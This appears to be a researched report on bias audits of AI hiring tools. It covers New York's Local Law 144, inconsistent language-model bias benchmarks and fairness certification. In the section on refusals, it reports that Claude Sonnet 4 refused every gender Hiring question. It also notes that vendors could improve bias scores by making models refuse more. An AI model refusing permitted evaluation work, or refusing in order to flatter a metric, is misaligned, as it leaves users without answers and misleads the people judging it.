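| What did the audit compare? | Every candidate model; the rule for choosing among them; which candidates make identical predictions |
| How much is the comparison worth? | How often the result changes on a rerun with complete labels; how many labels were available and how many records were unknown; whether labels are missing at random or more often for some groups |
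| Who bears the cost? | Gaps between combinations of groups, such as Black women and White men; accuracy for the worst-off group; which group that is and how often it changes between runs |

The last row is included because a narrower gap can be misleading. One adjustment narrowed a gap in error rates but lowered accuracy by 13.3 percentage points, both overall and for the worst-off group. If a report had given only the gap, the adjustment would have looked like an improvement.

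Tomar thinks Local Law 144 already largely covers three of the items: the number of unknown records, the results for combined groups and the accuracy of the worst-off group. The claim is weak for the third item, because the law requires no accuracy figures. Tomar links that item to the rule that lets auditors leave out groups below 2%. For New York's audits, the most useful addition would probably be an account of who doesn't state their race or sex. An auditor can't know this fully, but could follow up with a sample of the people who left those fields blank.

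### Whose applicants the audit measured

An audit can have complete records and still leave out the employer's own applicants. The city's rule distinguishes historical data, which come from real use of the tool, from test data, which are any other data. Auditors should use historical data unless there is too little for a "statistically significant" audit, and the city lets them interpret that phrase. Gerchick and colleagues found that 75% of the reports they collected used historical data and 16% used test data. They couldn't identify the type in the other 9%.

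Test data can be good, as matched résumés show, but the city required only an explanation of where such data came from. Some auditors made up applicants' scores with a random-number function. If the same random process generates everyone's score, all groups will get similar rates, whatever the tool does with real people. Another set of test data produced exactly equal selection rates for every group.

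The city's guidance also permits test data when an employer doesn't collect demographic information. An employer that never asks applicants their race or sex can therefore comply without learning anything about how the tool treats them.

Pooling companies' records can hide a disparity at one employer even when all the data are real. Employers may rely on an audit of several companies' combined records if they contributed their own or have never used the tool before. The companies need not have hired for the same kind of job. Suppose an employer contributes records for 100 men, of whom 50 advanced, and 100 women, of whom 25 did. The ratio of its women's advancement rate to its men's is 0.5. Other companies contribute records for 4,900 men and 4,900 women, and half of each group advanced. The pooled ratio is 0.99, and the employer can post that figure on its website.

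Gerchick and colleagues often could not tell from the reports they read how much of the pooled data came from the employer that had posted the audit. Banning pooling would be a poor remedy, because a small employer might then never have enough applicants for a useful result. Publishing the employer's own figures beside the pooled ones would solve most of the problem.

The researchers also found what they call silent duplicates, identical results that appear more than once without explanation. They think reports posted by JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington on tools from the vendor HireVue probably include results from the same underlying analyses. Pooling data might explain this, and the law allows it. But a reader who treats the four reports as independent evidence about the tools will overestimate how much is known. All the duplicates appeared in audits by DCI Consulting Group.

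For tools that give scores, the prescribed metric can also use a different cutoff from the employer's. The law counts everyone above the median score as successful, while an employer might interview only the top 5%. Suppose two groups of equal size have normally distributed scores with the same spread and averages a fifth of a standard deviation apart. The lower-scoring group's selection rate is 0.85 times the other group's with a cutoff at the median, and 0.66 times with a cutoff at the top 5%. For this reason, Gerchick and colleagues want auditors to report disparities across the whole range of scores.

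More generally, any audit can mislead if the company under audit chooses the data.

### Claims the audits could not support

Some companies added their own verdicts to the figures. One audit that used only test data had a green, yellow and red dashboard, and every result for the tool was green, meaning "clear". Such a dashboard can support, at most, a claim about those test data.

One auditor stated whether tools had "passed" its standards, even in audits where the vast majority of applicants had no recorded race or sex. Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit by this auditor in which a tool had failed in any respect. The tools may all have been good, or the standards may have been easy to meet. In the audits with so much missing data, the results applied only to the minority of applicants who had stated their race and sex, which a reader could not tell from the word "passed".

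One vendor wrote that its audit had ensured that its screening features "are not influenced by any biases". The public version apparently gave neither the number of applicants in each group nor how many were missing from the audit, so readers could not check even the ratios. No audit under this law could justify a claim about "any biases", because the law requires tests only for sex, race and ethnicity, not for age or disability.

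Gerchick and colleagues recommend that auditors give a verdict, because job seekers and policymakers need results they can understand, but they want published guidelines for reaching it.

### Employers that publish no audit

Published audits are also a selected group. In *Null Compliance*, Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024) had 155 students act as job seekers and look for the required audit reports and notices from 391 employers. The students found audit reports from 18 and notices from 13.

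The other 373 employers may not have broken the law by not posting an audit. The city's rule covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives the output more weight than any other criterion, or lets it overrule other conclusions. One employer may therefore need an audit while another using the same software does not. Employers make this judgement themselves, and outsiders have no formal way to challenge it. Some of the 373 may use no such tool. Others may never have heard of the law, may still be looking for an auditor, or may have withheld a bad result.

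Wright and colleagues call the situation "null compliance". Outsiders can count the employers that comply but can't tell how many of the others are violating the law. Wright and colleagues acknowledge that regulators often let companies decide whether a rule applies to them, but this law depends on publicity. It is supposed to help job seekers avoid discriminatory tools, and so push employers towards better ones, but job seekers can't avoid tools they don't know about.

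Employers also have a financial reason not to publish their audits. Wright and colleagues put the maximum fine at $547,500 a year, or $1,500 a day, and a discrimination case can cost far more. An employer with a low ratio might reasonably fear that publishing it would lead to such a case, so the published ratios are probably better than those of all the tools in use. Gerchick and colleagues report that 96% of the 386 ratios in Wright and colleagues' sample were above 0.8. This is compatible with the finding that 53% of audits contain a ratio below 0.8, because each audit may include many ratios.

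An auditor can count the applicants missing from an audit and calculate a range of possible results, but nobody can do this for missing audits because nobody knows how many tools should have been audited.

### How the city has enforced the law

The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection has relied mainly on complaints to enforce the city's AI hiring law. In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller published an audit of that enforcement between July 2023 and June 2025 and called it "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). When the Comptroller's staff made test calls to the city's hotline about hiring tools, 75% never reached the department. Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* reports that the hotline told one caller to take the complaint to the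 employer accused of the violation. The department had received very few complaints, but because of these problems with the hotline, the low number is poor evidence that employers were complying.

The department had also reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential violations at the same companies, concerning the quality of the audits, the auditors' independence, the data and methods, and publication. Nobody had established that these were breaches. All 32 companies came from lists of published audits compiled by researchers at Cornell University and the American Civil Liberties Union, so neither review could have caught an employer that had published nothing.

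In its response, the department said it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and blamed limited resources for its reliance on complaints. It accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised to route complaints properly, train staff, consult the city's technology office and use more interviews and demonstrations of the tools. It declined to study why complaints were so rare or to set up a process for finding violations nobody had complained about, and it would not commit to investigating all the potential violations the Comptroller had found. This account comes from Timko and Schmidt, who write for DCI Consulting Group, the firm whose audits contained the duplicates. DCI sells bias audits and stands to gain if employers expect tougher enforcement.

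The department's new commissioner, Samuel Levine, has since set out a strategy for regulating AI. The strategy, published in autumn 2026, emphasises enforcing existing laws, according to The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections*. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), a law firm's warning to clients, reports that the department has a bigger budget, more staff and a new research and analytics division, and that automated decisions are among its priorities. The firm advises companies to list the automated hiring tools they use. The extra staff could check published audits more carefully. The department would also have to reverse its earlier refusal to look beyond complaints if it wanted to find employers that failed to publish a required audit.

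## Comparing vendors: why bias scores do not give a ranking

Suppose a buyer has two audit reports, each covering 100 women and 100 men. A screening tool has an impact ratio of 0.8 in one report, and a rival's tool has a ratio of 0.9 in the other. Chance could explain the gap even if both employers had similar jobs and applicants, which readers of New York's audits often can't check. The second ratio is 1.125 times the first, but the 95% confidence interval for that figure runs from 0.73 to 1.72. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference this size, the buyer would need data on about 2,700 women and 2,700 men for each tool.

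Language models are easier to compare because an auditor can give them all the same questions. But a buyer can use the resulting ranking only if the models stay in the same order when the questions change. If the buyer wants to conclude that one model is less biased in general, other tests of the same bias should also produce a similar order.

### Reliability and agreement

A test is reliable to the extent that it would give the same result on a fresh sample of items. Detecting bias requires less reliability than ranking vendors does. A bathroom scale that is off by up to five kilos can show that two brothers are both overweight, but it may not show which is heavier.

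A common measure is split-half reliability. The auditor divides the questions into two halves, scores every model on each half and calculates the correlation between the two sets of scores. A correlation near 1 means that the halves order the models in much the same way, and one near 0 means that a model's score on one half says nothing about its score on the other. Since half a test is noisier than a whole one, the auditor then adjusts the correlation *r* with the Spearman-Brown formula:

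reliability of the whole test = 2*r*/(1 + *r*)

A correlation of 0.24 between the halves, for instance, gives a reliability of about 0.39.

Kendall's W measures agreement between tests. Each test ranks the models, and the auditor adds up each model's ranks. If the tests agree, some models end up with low totals and others with high ones. If they don't, the totals are all similar. With *m* tests and *n* models,

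W = 12*S* / [*m*²(*n*³ − *n*)]

where *S* is the sum of the squared differences between each model's total and the average total. If three tests all rank three models in the order A, B, C, the totals are 3, 6 and 9, *S* is 18 and W is 1. If the orders are ABC, BCA and CAB, every total is 6 and W is 0.

Random orders rarely give a W of exactly 0. The average is 1/*m*, or 0.125 for eight tests, so an auditor has to compare the observed W with the values that random orders would give.

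### Ten tests on ten models

Guey and colleagues measured both properties in a study of ten gender-bias tests and ten models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2 and Mistral Large. The tests had 268 items in total, with 12 to 40 in each, and covered 40 occupations. They accessed every model through the same service, set the temperature to zero and asked each question three times. They converted the results to a common scale, on which a positive score means the model favoured men or followed the stereotype and a negative score means it favoured women.

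The table covers the eight tests that detected bias and leaves out BBQ and BiasAsker, which the models mostly answered neutrally.

| Test | What the model does | Reliability | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marked Personas | Describes an invented person | 0.39 | +0.57 |
| WinoBias | Decides whom a pronoun refers to | 0.57 | +0.27 |
| OpinionQA | Answers a survey about work | 0.04 | +0.19 |
| Discrim-Eval | Makes yes-or-no decisions about people | None | 0.00 |
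| BOLD | Writes freely from a prompt | None | −0.04 |
| Reference Letters | Writes a reference | None | −0.04 |
| Hiring | Chooses between two equal candidates | 0.56 | −0.37 |
| BiasLab | Agrees or disagrees with mirrored statements | 0.11 | −0.38 |

"None" means that the two halves of the test tended to put the models in opposite orders. For every test, differences between the models accounted for at most 12% of the variation in scores. The rest came from differences between the questions.

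The eight tests did not agree on a ranking of the models. Kendall's W, which runs from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (complete agreement), was 0.07, and random rankings would agree at least that well 83% of the time (p = 0.83). The calculation covers nine models and excludes Claude Sonnet 4, which refused to answer the Hiring questions.

A buyer's ranking of vendors could depend heavily on the choice of test, even between the two most reliable tests. Mistral Large was the least biased of the nine models on Hiring (0.00) and the most biased on WinoBias (0.83). GPT-5.2 was the least biased on WinoBias (0.11) but the third most biased on Hiring (−0.62). Across the nine models, the rank correlation between the two tests is about −0.6. Nine models are too few to rule out chance, but noise alone would tend to pull the correlation towards zero rather than make it negative.

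A possible explanation is that the models differ in how far they lean towards women overall. A stronger lean would cancel out the stereotype on WinoBias and so look like less bias, but it would look like more bias on Hiring. When Guey and colleagues ranked the models by signed scores instead of the size of the bias, W rose to 0.21, just short of statistical significance. They attribute the increase to a shared lean of this kind, which is different from agreement on which model is most biased.

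### Weaker models made the tests more reliable

The tests might disagree because today's leading models are too similar to rank. To check, Guey and colleagues added six older or smaller models, such as GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 3.2 3B. With greater differences between models, some tests became more reliable. Reliability rose from 0.39 to 0.71 for Marked Personas, from 0.11 to 0.22 for BiasLab and from 0.04 to 0.13 for OpinionQA.

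Including the six weaker models did not improve agreement between the tests. Only six of the eight tests were available for all sixteen models, and with six tests, random rankings would give an average W of about 0.17. The observed W was 0.16 for the leading models, 0.13 for all sixteen and 0.11 for the six weaker ones. The weaker group scored as more biased than the leading group on only two of the six tests.

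Guey and colleagues conclude that the tests probably measure different things. The evidence for this is weaker than it appears, because most of the tests remained unreliable. If two tests measure exactly the same thing and their errors are independent, their scores should correlate at about the square root of the product of their reliabilities. For Marked Personas and BiasLab with all sixteen models, that is √(0.71 × 0.22), or about 0.40. For Marked Personas and OpinionQA, it is about 0.30. Tests this noisy would disagree a lot even if they measured the same bias. Hiring and WinoBias would have made a better check, but the researchers did not run them on the weaker models.

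Forced choices favoured women, while invented personas favoured men. This split by format is stronger evidence for their conclusion, because random errors would not produce it. The pattern isn't universal, since Discrim-Eval also asks for decisions and showed no overall lean. But it gives buyers a practical reason to distrust a general ranking, because a model that is good for writing job advertisements might be a poor choice for shortlisting applicants.

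### Class and age

Guey and colleagues repeated the study for social class and age, using 124 items for each and leaving out the two tests that only work for gender.

The results for class resembled those for gender. W was 0.10 (p = 0.82), based on the six tests on which the models differed. The formats disagreed even more than they did for gender. On a scale from −1 to 1, the Hiring score was −0.96, meaning the models almost always favoured the working-class candidate. BiasLab's score was −0.90, while the personas' score was +0.30, mildly towards the stereotype.

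The tests did appear to agree on age. W was 0.32, and random orders would agree at least that well only about 1.2% of the time. But this result covers only seven models, because the other three each lacked a usable score on at least one test. It also depends on which tests are included. Excluding BBQ and BiasAsker, as the gender analysis did, raises p from about 0.012 to 0.054. Excluding BiasAsker and OpinionQA, the two tests on which the models barely differed by age, raises it to 0.14. Guey and colleagues do not base any conclusions on the age result. With so few models, it could be a real but weak signal or a false alarm.

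### How many questions a reliable test needs

An auditor can use the Spearman-Brown formula to estimate how long a test must be to reach a given reliability. If a test has reliability *r* and the target is *r*\*, the auditor must multiply its length by:

*k* = *r*\*(1 − *r*) / [*r*(1 − *r*\*)]

Marked Personas has a reliability of 0.392 with 40 items. To reach 0.8, a common target, it would need about 248 items, 6.2 times as many (0.8 × 0.608 / (0.392 × 0.2)). By the same calculation, BiasLab would need about 1,000 items instead of 32, and Hiring would need 38 instead of 12.

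These figures are rough because the reliability estimates are uncertain. The 95% interval for the reliability of Marked Personas runs from −0.20 to 0.97. If the true value were 0.2, the test would need 640 items, and if it were 0.7, about 69. Adding items would also make a test's results more consistent only with repeats of the same test. The calculation gives no reason to expect that 248 persona items and 38 hiring items would put the models in the same order.

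Guey and colleagues rebuilt all ten tests but have not checked their versions against the originals' published results. BiasLab is their own instrument, although leaving it out changes W only from 0.07 to 0.08. They also created the Hiring test, one of only two with moderate reliability, for this study. With nine models and eight tests, W had to exceed 0.23 to count as significant, so the study can rule out strong agreement but not weak agreement.

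### Larger and smaller studies of the same problem

A study with many more models and questions makes small samples a less likely explanation for the disagreement. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 56 benchmarks on 53 models, with up to 1,000 questions each. They dropped eight benchmarks that barely separated the models or gave unreliable rankings. They grouped the rest by what each was supposed to measure and checked whether benchmarks in the same group ranked the models similarly.

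Bias benchmarks often did not correlate with one another, and some pairs had correlations near or below zero, whereas benchmarks of abilities such as reasoning and general knowledge mostly did correlate. The design of a bias benchmark mattered more than the group it was about. The average correlation between race and gender scores from the same benchmark was 0.72 higher than the average correlation between scores for the same characteristic from different benchmarks.

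These results support the main finding of Guey and colleagues, and the contrast with ability tests suggests that the problem isn't inherent in benchmarks. Desai and colleagues are cautious about the cause, since "bias" may cover several different properties, in which case two sound benchmarks could disagree.

An earlier study by IBM researchers, *Are Bias Evaluation Methods Biased?* (Berrayana, Rooney and colleagues, 2025), removed some of the differences between tests before comparing them. It measured gender and nationality bias in five models using three methods, with the same list of nationalities throughout. The first method was BBQ. In the second, a language model judged the answers to about 350 loaded questions per category, such as why men are bad with children. The third changed the gender or nationality in a prompt and measured how much the emotional tone of the answer changed.

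The rankings differed widely between measures. On nationality, Llama 3.1 8B came last on BBQ, second on the judge's scores and third on tone. On gender, Flan-T5-XL came first on the judge's scores and last on tone. Some of this disagreement may come from flaws in the judge's scoring. It gave 7 out of 10 for fairness to the answer that men are obsessed with sports because "They are competitive", but 5 to a longer answer about social and historical causes, which counted as biased under the researchers' rule. The judge, Llama 3.1 70B, was also one of the five models under test.

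Berrayana and colleagues compared the rankings by eye and did not estimate each method's reliability, so they can't separate real disagreement from noise. They reach the same finding as the two larger studies but draw a different lesson. They still consider a model's rank more meaningful than its score, because a score of 0.85 means little without knowing how other models scored. That is reasonable within a single method, but their results give a buyer no way to tell which rank to believe when methods disagree.

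### The benchmark that vendors report most

Vendors' own documents offer little to compare. Desai and colleagues checked which of the bias benchmarks in their study appeared in recent model releases. The releases of OpenAI's GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 used BBQ accuracy as their only bias benchmark. The Claude Opus 4.6 release used BBQ accuracy and one other, and several releases from other companies included none of the benchmarks in the study.

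BBQ is a poor basis for choosing between leading models because it is saturated: nearly all of them get almost the same score. In the study by Guey and colleagues, differences between models accounted for 0.5% of the variation in BBQ scores. Including the weaker models raised that to about 11%, so saturation depends on which models an auditor compares. BBQ also separated the models much better on age than on gender. A saturated test can still expose an outlier. On BiasAsker, the typical model answered that the groups were equal 98% of the time, but Gemini 3 Flash did so only 45% of the time.

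When models do score differently on BBQ, the difference may reflect reasoning ability rather than bias. Desai and colleagues found that BBQ accuracy was more closely related to reasoning benchmarks than to other bias benchmarks. One BBQ question describes Maria and John going to the gym together and asks who is strong. The correct answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A model may answer "John" because of a stereotype or because it reasons badly, and the accuracy score counts both as the same error. A vendor's newer model could therefore score higher on BBQ because it reasons better, even if it is no less biased.

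A model also loses points for the opposite error. In a question that Berrayana and colleagues discuss, someone invites a British friend and an Iranian friend to an event and regrets it because "the other one", meaning the British friend, was rude to the guests. Llama 3.1 8B said that nobody could tell who was rude, which BBQ counts as wrong. Berrayana and colleagues defend the answer, arguing that one rude evening doesn't make someone a rude person. The text does identify the rude friend, so BBQ's answer is easier to defend than they suggest. But the mistake is excessive caution or poor reading, and it would be odd to call the model more prejudiced because of it.

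Two reports may use "BBQ score" for different measures. The benchmark has an accuracy score and separate bias scores, and *Intersectional Fairness in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that studies calculate the bias scores with different formulas. A reader therefore can't tell whether a difference between two published scores comes from the models or the formulas.

### Models that refuse to answer

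Claude Sonnet 4 refused all the gender questions in the Hiring test, explaining that it could not decide from names alone. Guey and colleagues think this is arguably the right response, but the refusals left the model without a score, so they had to remove it from the ranking. On age, neither Claude nor GPT-5.2 gave a usable hiring answer. Claude refused only 8% of the time when the candidates differed by class, so a model's refusal rate on one characteristic is a poor guide to its rate on another.

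How an audit counts refusals can decide which model looks better. Suppose model A answers all 100 questions and gives 20 stereotyped answers. Model B refuses 80 questions and gives 10 stereotyped answers to the other 20. B gives stereotyped answers to 10% of all the questions and A to 20%, so B seems less biased. But among only the questions each model answered, B's rate is 50% and A's is still 20%.

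Both calculations are valid. The first indicates how often a user would see a stereotyped answer, and the second indicates how the model behaves when it answers. A vendor could improve its model's result on the first measure just by making the model refuse more. Guey and colleagues recommend reporting refusals separately, alongside the bias score. A high refusal rate may be enough reason for a buyer to reject a model, since a screening tool that declines to assess most applicants is not much use.

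### The winner's curse

Picking the best score from a list introduces another error, which statisticians call the winner's curse, even if the test is sound and every model answers. Suppose ten models each have a 20% chance of giving a stereotyped answer to any question, and an auditor puts 100 questions to each. If their chance errors are independent, the best score will typically be about 14% and the worst about 26%. A buyer who picks the model with the best score will still get stereotyped answers to about 20% of new questions.

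Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, estimated how much luck inflates the top score on public leaderboards. They repeatedly ranked the models on random samples of a benchmark's tasks and measured how far the winner's score in each sample exceeded its score on the whole benchmark. They then scaled the result to the benchmark's full size. To test the method, they picked winners on half of the tasks and checked them on the other half. The correction reduced the average error in the top score from 2.38 percentage points to 0.73.

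On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks, the two leaders among 173 entries tied at 79.2%. Xu and colleagues estimate that luck added about 0.9 points to that score. The record rose 13 times in 2025, seven of them by less than this amount. Either leader could plausibly have placed anywhere from first to sixth, and the researchers could not confidently separate the top 13 entries. Across 14 benchmarks, the estimated effect of luck ranged from 0.09 to 3.86 points, with the largest on a benchmark of only 50 tasks.

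None of these benchmarks measured bias, but the same arithmetic applies to any noisy score. Most bias tests in the study by Guey and colleagues were shorter than the shortest benchmark here, so the problem is probably worse for them. Halving the overstatement takes about four times as many tasks. Xu and colleagues recommend publishing groups of models that the data can't separate, along with the range of ranks each model could plausibly hold. This correction deals only with luck in the choice of tasks, not with benchmarks that measure the wrong thing or vendors that have trained their models on the questions.

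### What a buyer can compare

Buyers still have to choose a model, and Berrayana and colleagues point out that companies usually pick one from an approved list, weighing safety against cost and accuracy. If auditors refuse to compare products, buyers will rely on price, reputation and marketing, which are probably worse guides to bias than a flawed test. A ranking also puts pressure on vendors to improve.

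This argument assumes that the flawed test carries some information about the buyer's intended use, but it may carry none. In *Bias in Language Models*, Lum, Anthis and colleagues (2024) compared standard tests of gender and occupation with three realistic tasks: writing bedtime stories, profiles of imaginary users and exercises for people learning English. They applied three metrics to each task. Among three sizes of Llama 2, the middle one was the least biased on all three standard tests, but in only two of the nine combinations of realistic task and metric. Picking one of the three models at random would identify the least biased in three of the nine on average. The results of the realistic tasks did not agree with one another either. The study covered only seven models, all now old, but it gives buyers a good reason to test models on the task they will use them for.

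Rankings can be fairly stable when only the wording of a question changes, but they shift more when the task changes. *BiAxisBias* (Gan, Dong and Li, 2026) tested eight models on 200 stereotyped statements, using five wordings to ask whether the model agreed with each statement. Compared with the ranking from all five wordings together, four of the wordings each reversed at most one of the 28 pairs of models, and the fifth reversed four. Across four task formats, nine of the 28 pairs switched places at least once.

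Spreading the questions across different prompts reduced ranking errors. Gan and colleagues gave each model 200 questions in two ways and compared the results with the average over all 360 of their usable prompts. When they applied a single prompt to all 200 statements, about 21% of the pairs of models came out in the wrong order. When they used 200 random combinations of prompt and statement, about 5% did, and the audit was no more expensive to run. This is the best evidence here in favour of ranking, but it measures errors only against that particular set of prompts. The researchers did not weight the prompts by how often people use them, so the more accurate ranking may still be wrong for a given buyer.

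Averaging scores across different tests can also hide bias, because opposite biases can cancel out. GPT-5.2 averaged −0.05 over the eight gender tests, which looks nearly neutral, but it scored −0.62 on the Hiring test. For a buyer who needs a model for hiring, that score is more useful than the average. If one product has a smaller disparity than the others on every relevant test, the buyer can prefer it without averaging.

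The most useful comparison is therefore one that the buyer runs, or has an independent auditor run, on the intended task. It should meet the following conditions:

- **Same protocol.** Every product gets the same inputs at the settings the buyer will use, and the auditor treats refusals in the same way for all of them.
- **Same population.** The cases come from the people the buyer will assess, and no product loses cases that another keeps. In Li (2026), *Which population does a benchmark ranking describe?*, putting back items that a benchmark's makers had left out reversed one of 15 comparisons between models. The benchmark had nothing to do with bias, but the same could happen if an audit leaves out applicants with unusual careers.
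- **A named metric.** Suppose one tool selects 45% of women and 50% of men, and another selects 8% and 10%. The first has the better impact ratio, 0.9 against 0.8. The second has the smaller gap, 2 percentage points against 5.
- **An interval for the difference.** The auditor should calculate the difference between the products' disparities and an interval for that difference. Running both products on the same cases usually makes the interval narrower, because some of the chance variation affects both alike.
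- **A large enough gap.** The buyer decides beforehand how small a difference would be too small to matter, and prefers a product only if the whole interval is beyond that point. With many bidders, the auditor should also retest the winner on new cases.

Whether models can be ranked on bias depends on how much their disparities differ. Guey and colleagues suggest limiting rankings to models that differ greatly in capability, but their own results don't support this, since the tests still disagreed when much weaker models were added.

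A comparison that meets these conditions might read as follows, with invented figures:

The company took 3,000 résumés from its 2026 applicants for US sales jobs and changed the name on each from a man's to a woman's. Tool A (version 3.1) scored the women's versions 0.4 points lower on average, and tool B (version 2.0) 2.1 points lower. The difference between the tools was 1.7 points, with a 95% interval of 1.3 to 2.1. The company had decided in advance to ignore differences below 0.5 points. Neither tool refused any résumé.

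This supports choosing tool A over tool B for those jobs if the concern is bias against women's names, but not the broader claim that tool A is less biased, which would also cover race, age, other jobs and later versions. If the interval had run from −0.2 to 1.1, the buyer could not say which tool was better on this measure. It would then make sense to choose on other grounds, such as how well each tool tells qualified applicants from unqualified ones.

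## Deciding whether a pass can support a certificate

Running a comparison takes applicants' records, staff time and some knowledge of statistics. Many employers lack these and would rather rely on someone else's assurance that a tool is acceptable. Certification is meant to provide that assurance. A responsible body declares that a system meets a stated standard, and others may act on the declaration. A vendor with a good audit result has an obvious incentive to present it as a certificate, or as something a hurried buyer will mistake for one.

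### What a certificate adds to a score

Suppose a vendor's model gives neutral answers to 97% of the questions in a gender-bias benchmark. Calling that a pass requires a standard that sets the pass mark before anyone runs the test, along with the metric, the groups, the minimum sample and the treatment of refusals. The standard would also have to justify choosing 97% over 95% or 99%. On a saturated benchmark such as BBQ, most leading models would pass or fail together wherever the mark was set.

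The score also covers much less than the employer needs. It describes how a model answered those questions at certain settings, but the employer will use a screening product built on the model, with its own instructions and cut-off, on people applying for particular jobs. A certificate has to name the product, version, jobs and applicants it covers.

Fan and colleagues found that scores can shift between releases. A published score has no expiry date, so a certificate based on one needs an end date and a list of events that end it sooner, such as an update.

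Anyone can run a public benchmark, including the vendor, who can try several settings and publish the best result. An independent body would choose the cases itself and be paid whatever the outcome. Nobody is accountable if a benchmark score misleads, because the people who wrote the questions never examined the vendor's product and owe the employer nothing. A certifier signs its name, hears complaints and can withdraw the certificate. It may also lose money or reputation if it was careless, and without that risk it would have little reason to be strict.

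### Finding bias is easier than ruling it out

One violation refutes the claim that a tool has no disparity above the tolerance in any group, provided the auditor has allowed for chance, as Tang and colleagues' test for declaring violations does. A pass covers only the cases, groups and metrics that the auditor tested. For example, a tool that passes separate tests for sex and age can still reject older women disproportionately often.

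The number of possible groups doubles with each yes-or-no trait. Ten traits, such as being over 40 or having a disability, give 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations, so an audit with 5,000 test cases has fewer than five per combination on average. Even with five cases in each, a tool that gives everyone the same 50% chance of advancing would advance nobody in about one in 32 combinations, and so would appear to shut out about 32 of the 1,024. If the tool instead gave members of one combination a 30% chance, at least two of the five would still advance 47% of the time, which would look normal. Testing 1,000 cases per combination would require about a million cases.

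The same 5,000 cases can support coarser claims. There are 20 groups defined by one trait, averaging 2,500 cases each, and 180 defined by two, averaging 1,250. Real applicants aren't spread evenly, so some of these groups would be much smaller, but the data could still support a certificate limited to single traits and the larger pairs. An auditor could go further by assuming that a disparity in a rare combination would also show up in the broader groups that contain it, but the certificate would then depend on that assumption being correct.

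### The case for certifying anyway

The best argument for certificates is that they don't have to prove that a product is unbiased. A driving licence records that someone passed a standard test, and people don't take it as a promise that the driver will never crash. If a fairness certificate means only that a competent body checked a product against a published standard, untested combinations don't make it false.

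There is also a practical need for certification. Agarwal, Agarwal and Agarwal (2022) point out in *Fairness Score and Process Standardization* that many organisations buy AI systems without the money or expertise to test them. They propose that neutral agencies do the testing, as they already do for website security. One thorough audit could serve many employers, and a vendor might show a certifier confidential records that it would not show its customers.

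This is a good argument, but the analogy holds only if passing the test predicts good performance afterwards. That is doubtful for bias tests, because Jung and colleagues found a mismatch between questionnaire scores and reference letters. A certifier would have to show that its own test predicts disparities in real use.

### A fairness score with a certificate attached

Agarwal and colleagues worked their proposal out in detail. For each protected attribute, such as sex, the auditor calculates several metrics and the distance *d* of each from its ideal value, which is 0 for a difference and 1 for a ratio. With *n* metrics, the attribute's Bias Index is:

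BI = √[(*d*₁² + … + *d*<sub>n</sub>²)/*n*]

The Fairness Score combines the indexes of all *m* attributes:

FS = 1 − √[(BI₁² + … + BI<sub>m</sub>²)/*m*]

The certification process that Agarwal and colleagues propose provides much that a benchmark score alone lacks. A perfect system scores 1, and they count anything from 0.9 to 1.0 as fair. Their procedure has 12 steps. The auditor names the attributes and groups, sets a tolerance, checks the training data for unequal rates of favourable outcomes, runs the trained system on test data and compares its error rates between groups. A third party then issues the certificate, and the system is recertified periodically. If the developer withholds the training data, the certificate must disclose that the auditor could not check it.

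Because the Fairness Score averages several metrics, good results on most of them can hide a poor result on one. In one of the paper's examples, which uses an insurer's records of which customers wanted vehicle insurance, the ratio of women's rate of interest to men's was 0.75, below the four-fifths threshold. The other four metrics were close to ideal, so the Fairness Score came to 0.89. That is just short of the paper's own mark for a fair system, yet the paper reports no significant bias. In a credit dataset that the researchers had balanced by sex, the rates at which the model wrongly rated bad risks as good differed by 17 percentage points between men and women, but the Fairness Score was 0.91, which counts as fair. Under the procedure, the auditor also checks each metric separately against a 10% band, and the 17-point gap would fail that check, but there is no rule for what to do when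 the score and a metric disagree.

Adding attributes makes the problem worse. With five metrics and one attribute, a system can score 0.9 with a ratio as low as about 0.78 if everything else is near perfect. With ten attributes, one can have a ratio of about 0.30 if the other nine are perfect. A vendor could therefore improve its score by testing more attributes on which its product has no disparity.

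The procedure also doesn't require confidence intervals, and it tests attributes one at a time because Agarwal and colleagues consider testing them together too difficult. They acknowledge that whoever chooses the attributes and the groups to compare can manipulate the result. Dropping the combined score and requiring every metric to pass for every group would be safer, but fewer systems would qualify. Some combinations of metrics are also impossible to satisfy together because definitions of fairness conflict.

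### When passing an audit does certify a system

A recent theoretical result gives certification firmer support. In *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*, Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026) study audits in which the auditor uses each result to decide where to look next. The auditor looks for a failure mode, defined as a subgroup that makes up at least a minimum share of the population (5% in the experiments) and for which the system's average performance is below a set threshold.

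The audit tests the claim that no failure mode exists and the rival claim that the auditor's search will find one. Both tests use play-money bets like those of Chugg and colleagues, with wealth above 20 counting as strong evidence. Suppose the floor is 85% accuracy and the auditor bets that accuracy in a suspicious subgroup is only 70%. Each wrong answer multiplies the wealth by 0.30/0.15, or 2, and each right answer multiplies it by 0.70/0.85, or about 0.82. Five wrong answers in a row raise the wealth from 1 to 32, so the auditor can declare a failure.

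A pass takes longer to justify than a fail. The auditor must first use up a search budget fixed in advance, because Zhou and colleagues prove that no valid test can do better than chance at justifying a pass before then. The auditor then starts a second bet, this time in the system's favour. For a bet on 95% accuracy, each right answer multiplies the wealth by about 1.12 and each wrong one divides it by 3. To pass, the system needs at least 27 right answers in a row on the cases where the auditor most expects it to fail.

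Zhou and colleagues then prove that a pass can certify the system as a whole. Their result assumes that the auditor's strategy is certain to settle eventually on a failing subgroup whenever one exists. Under that assumption, as the search budget grows without limit, the search finds no failing subgroup if and only if the system has no failure mode.

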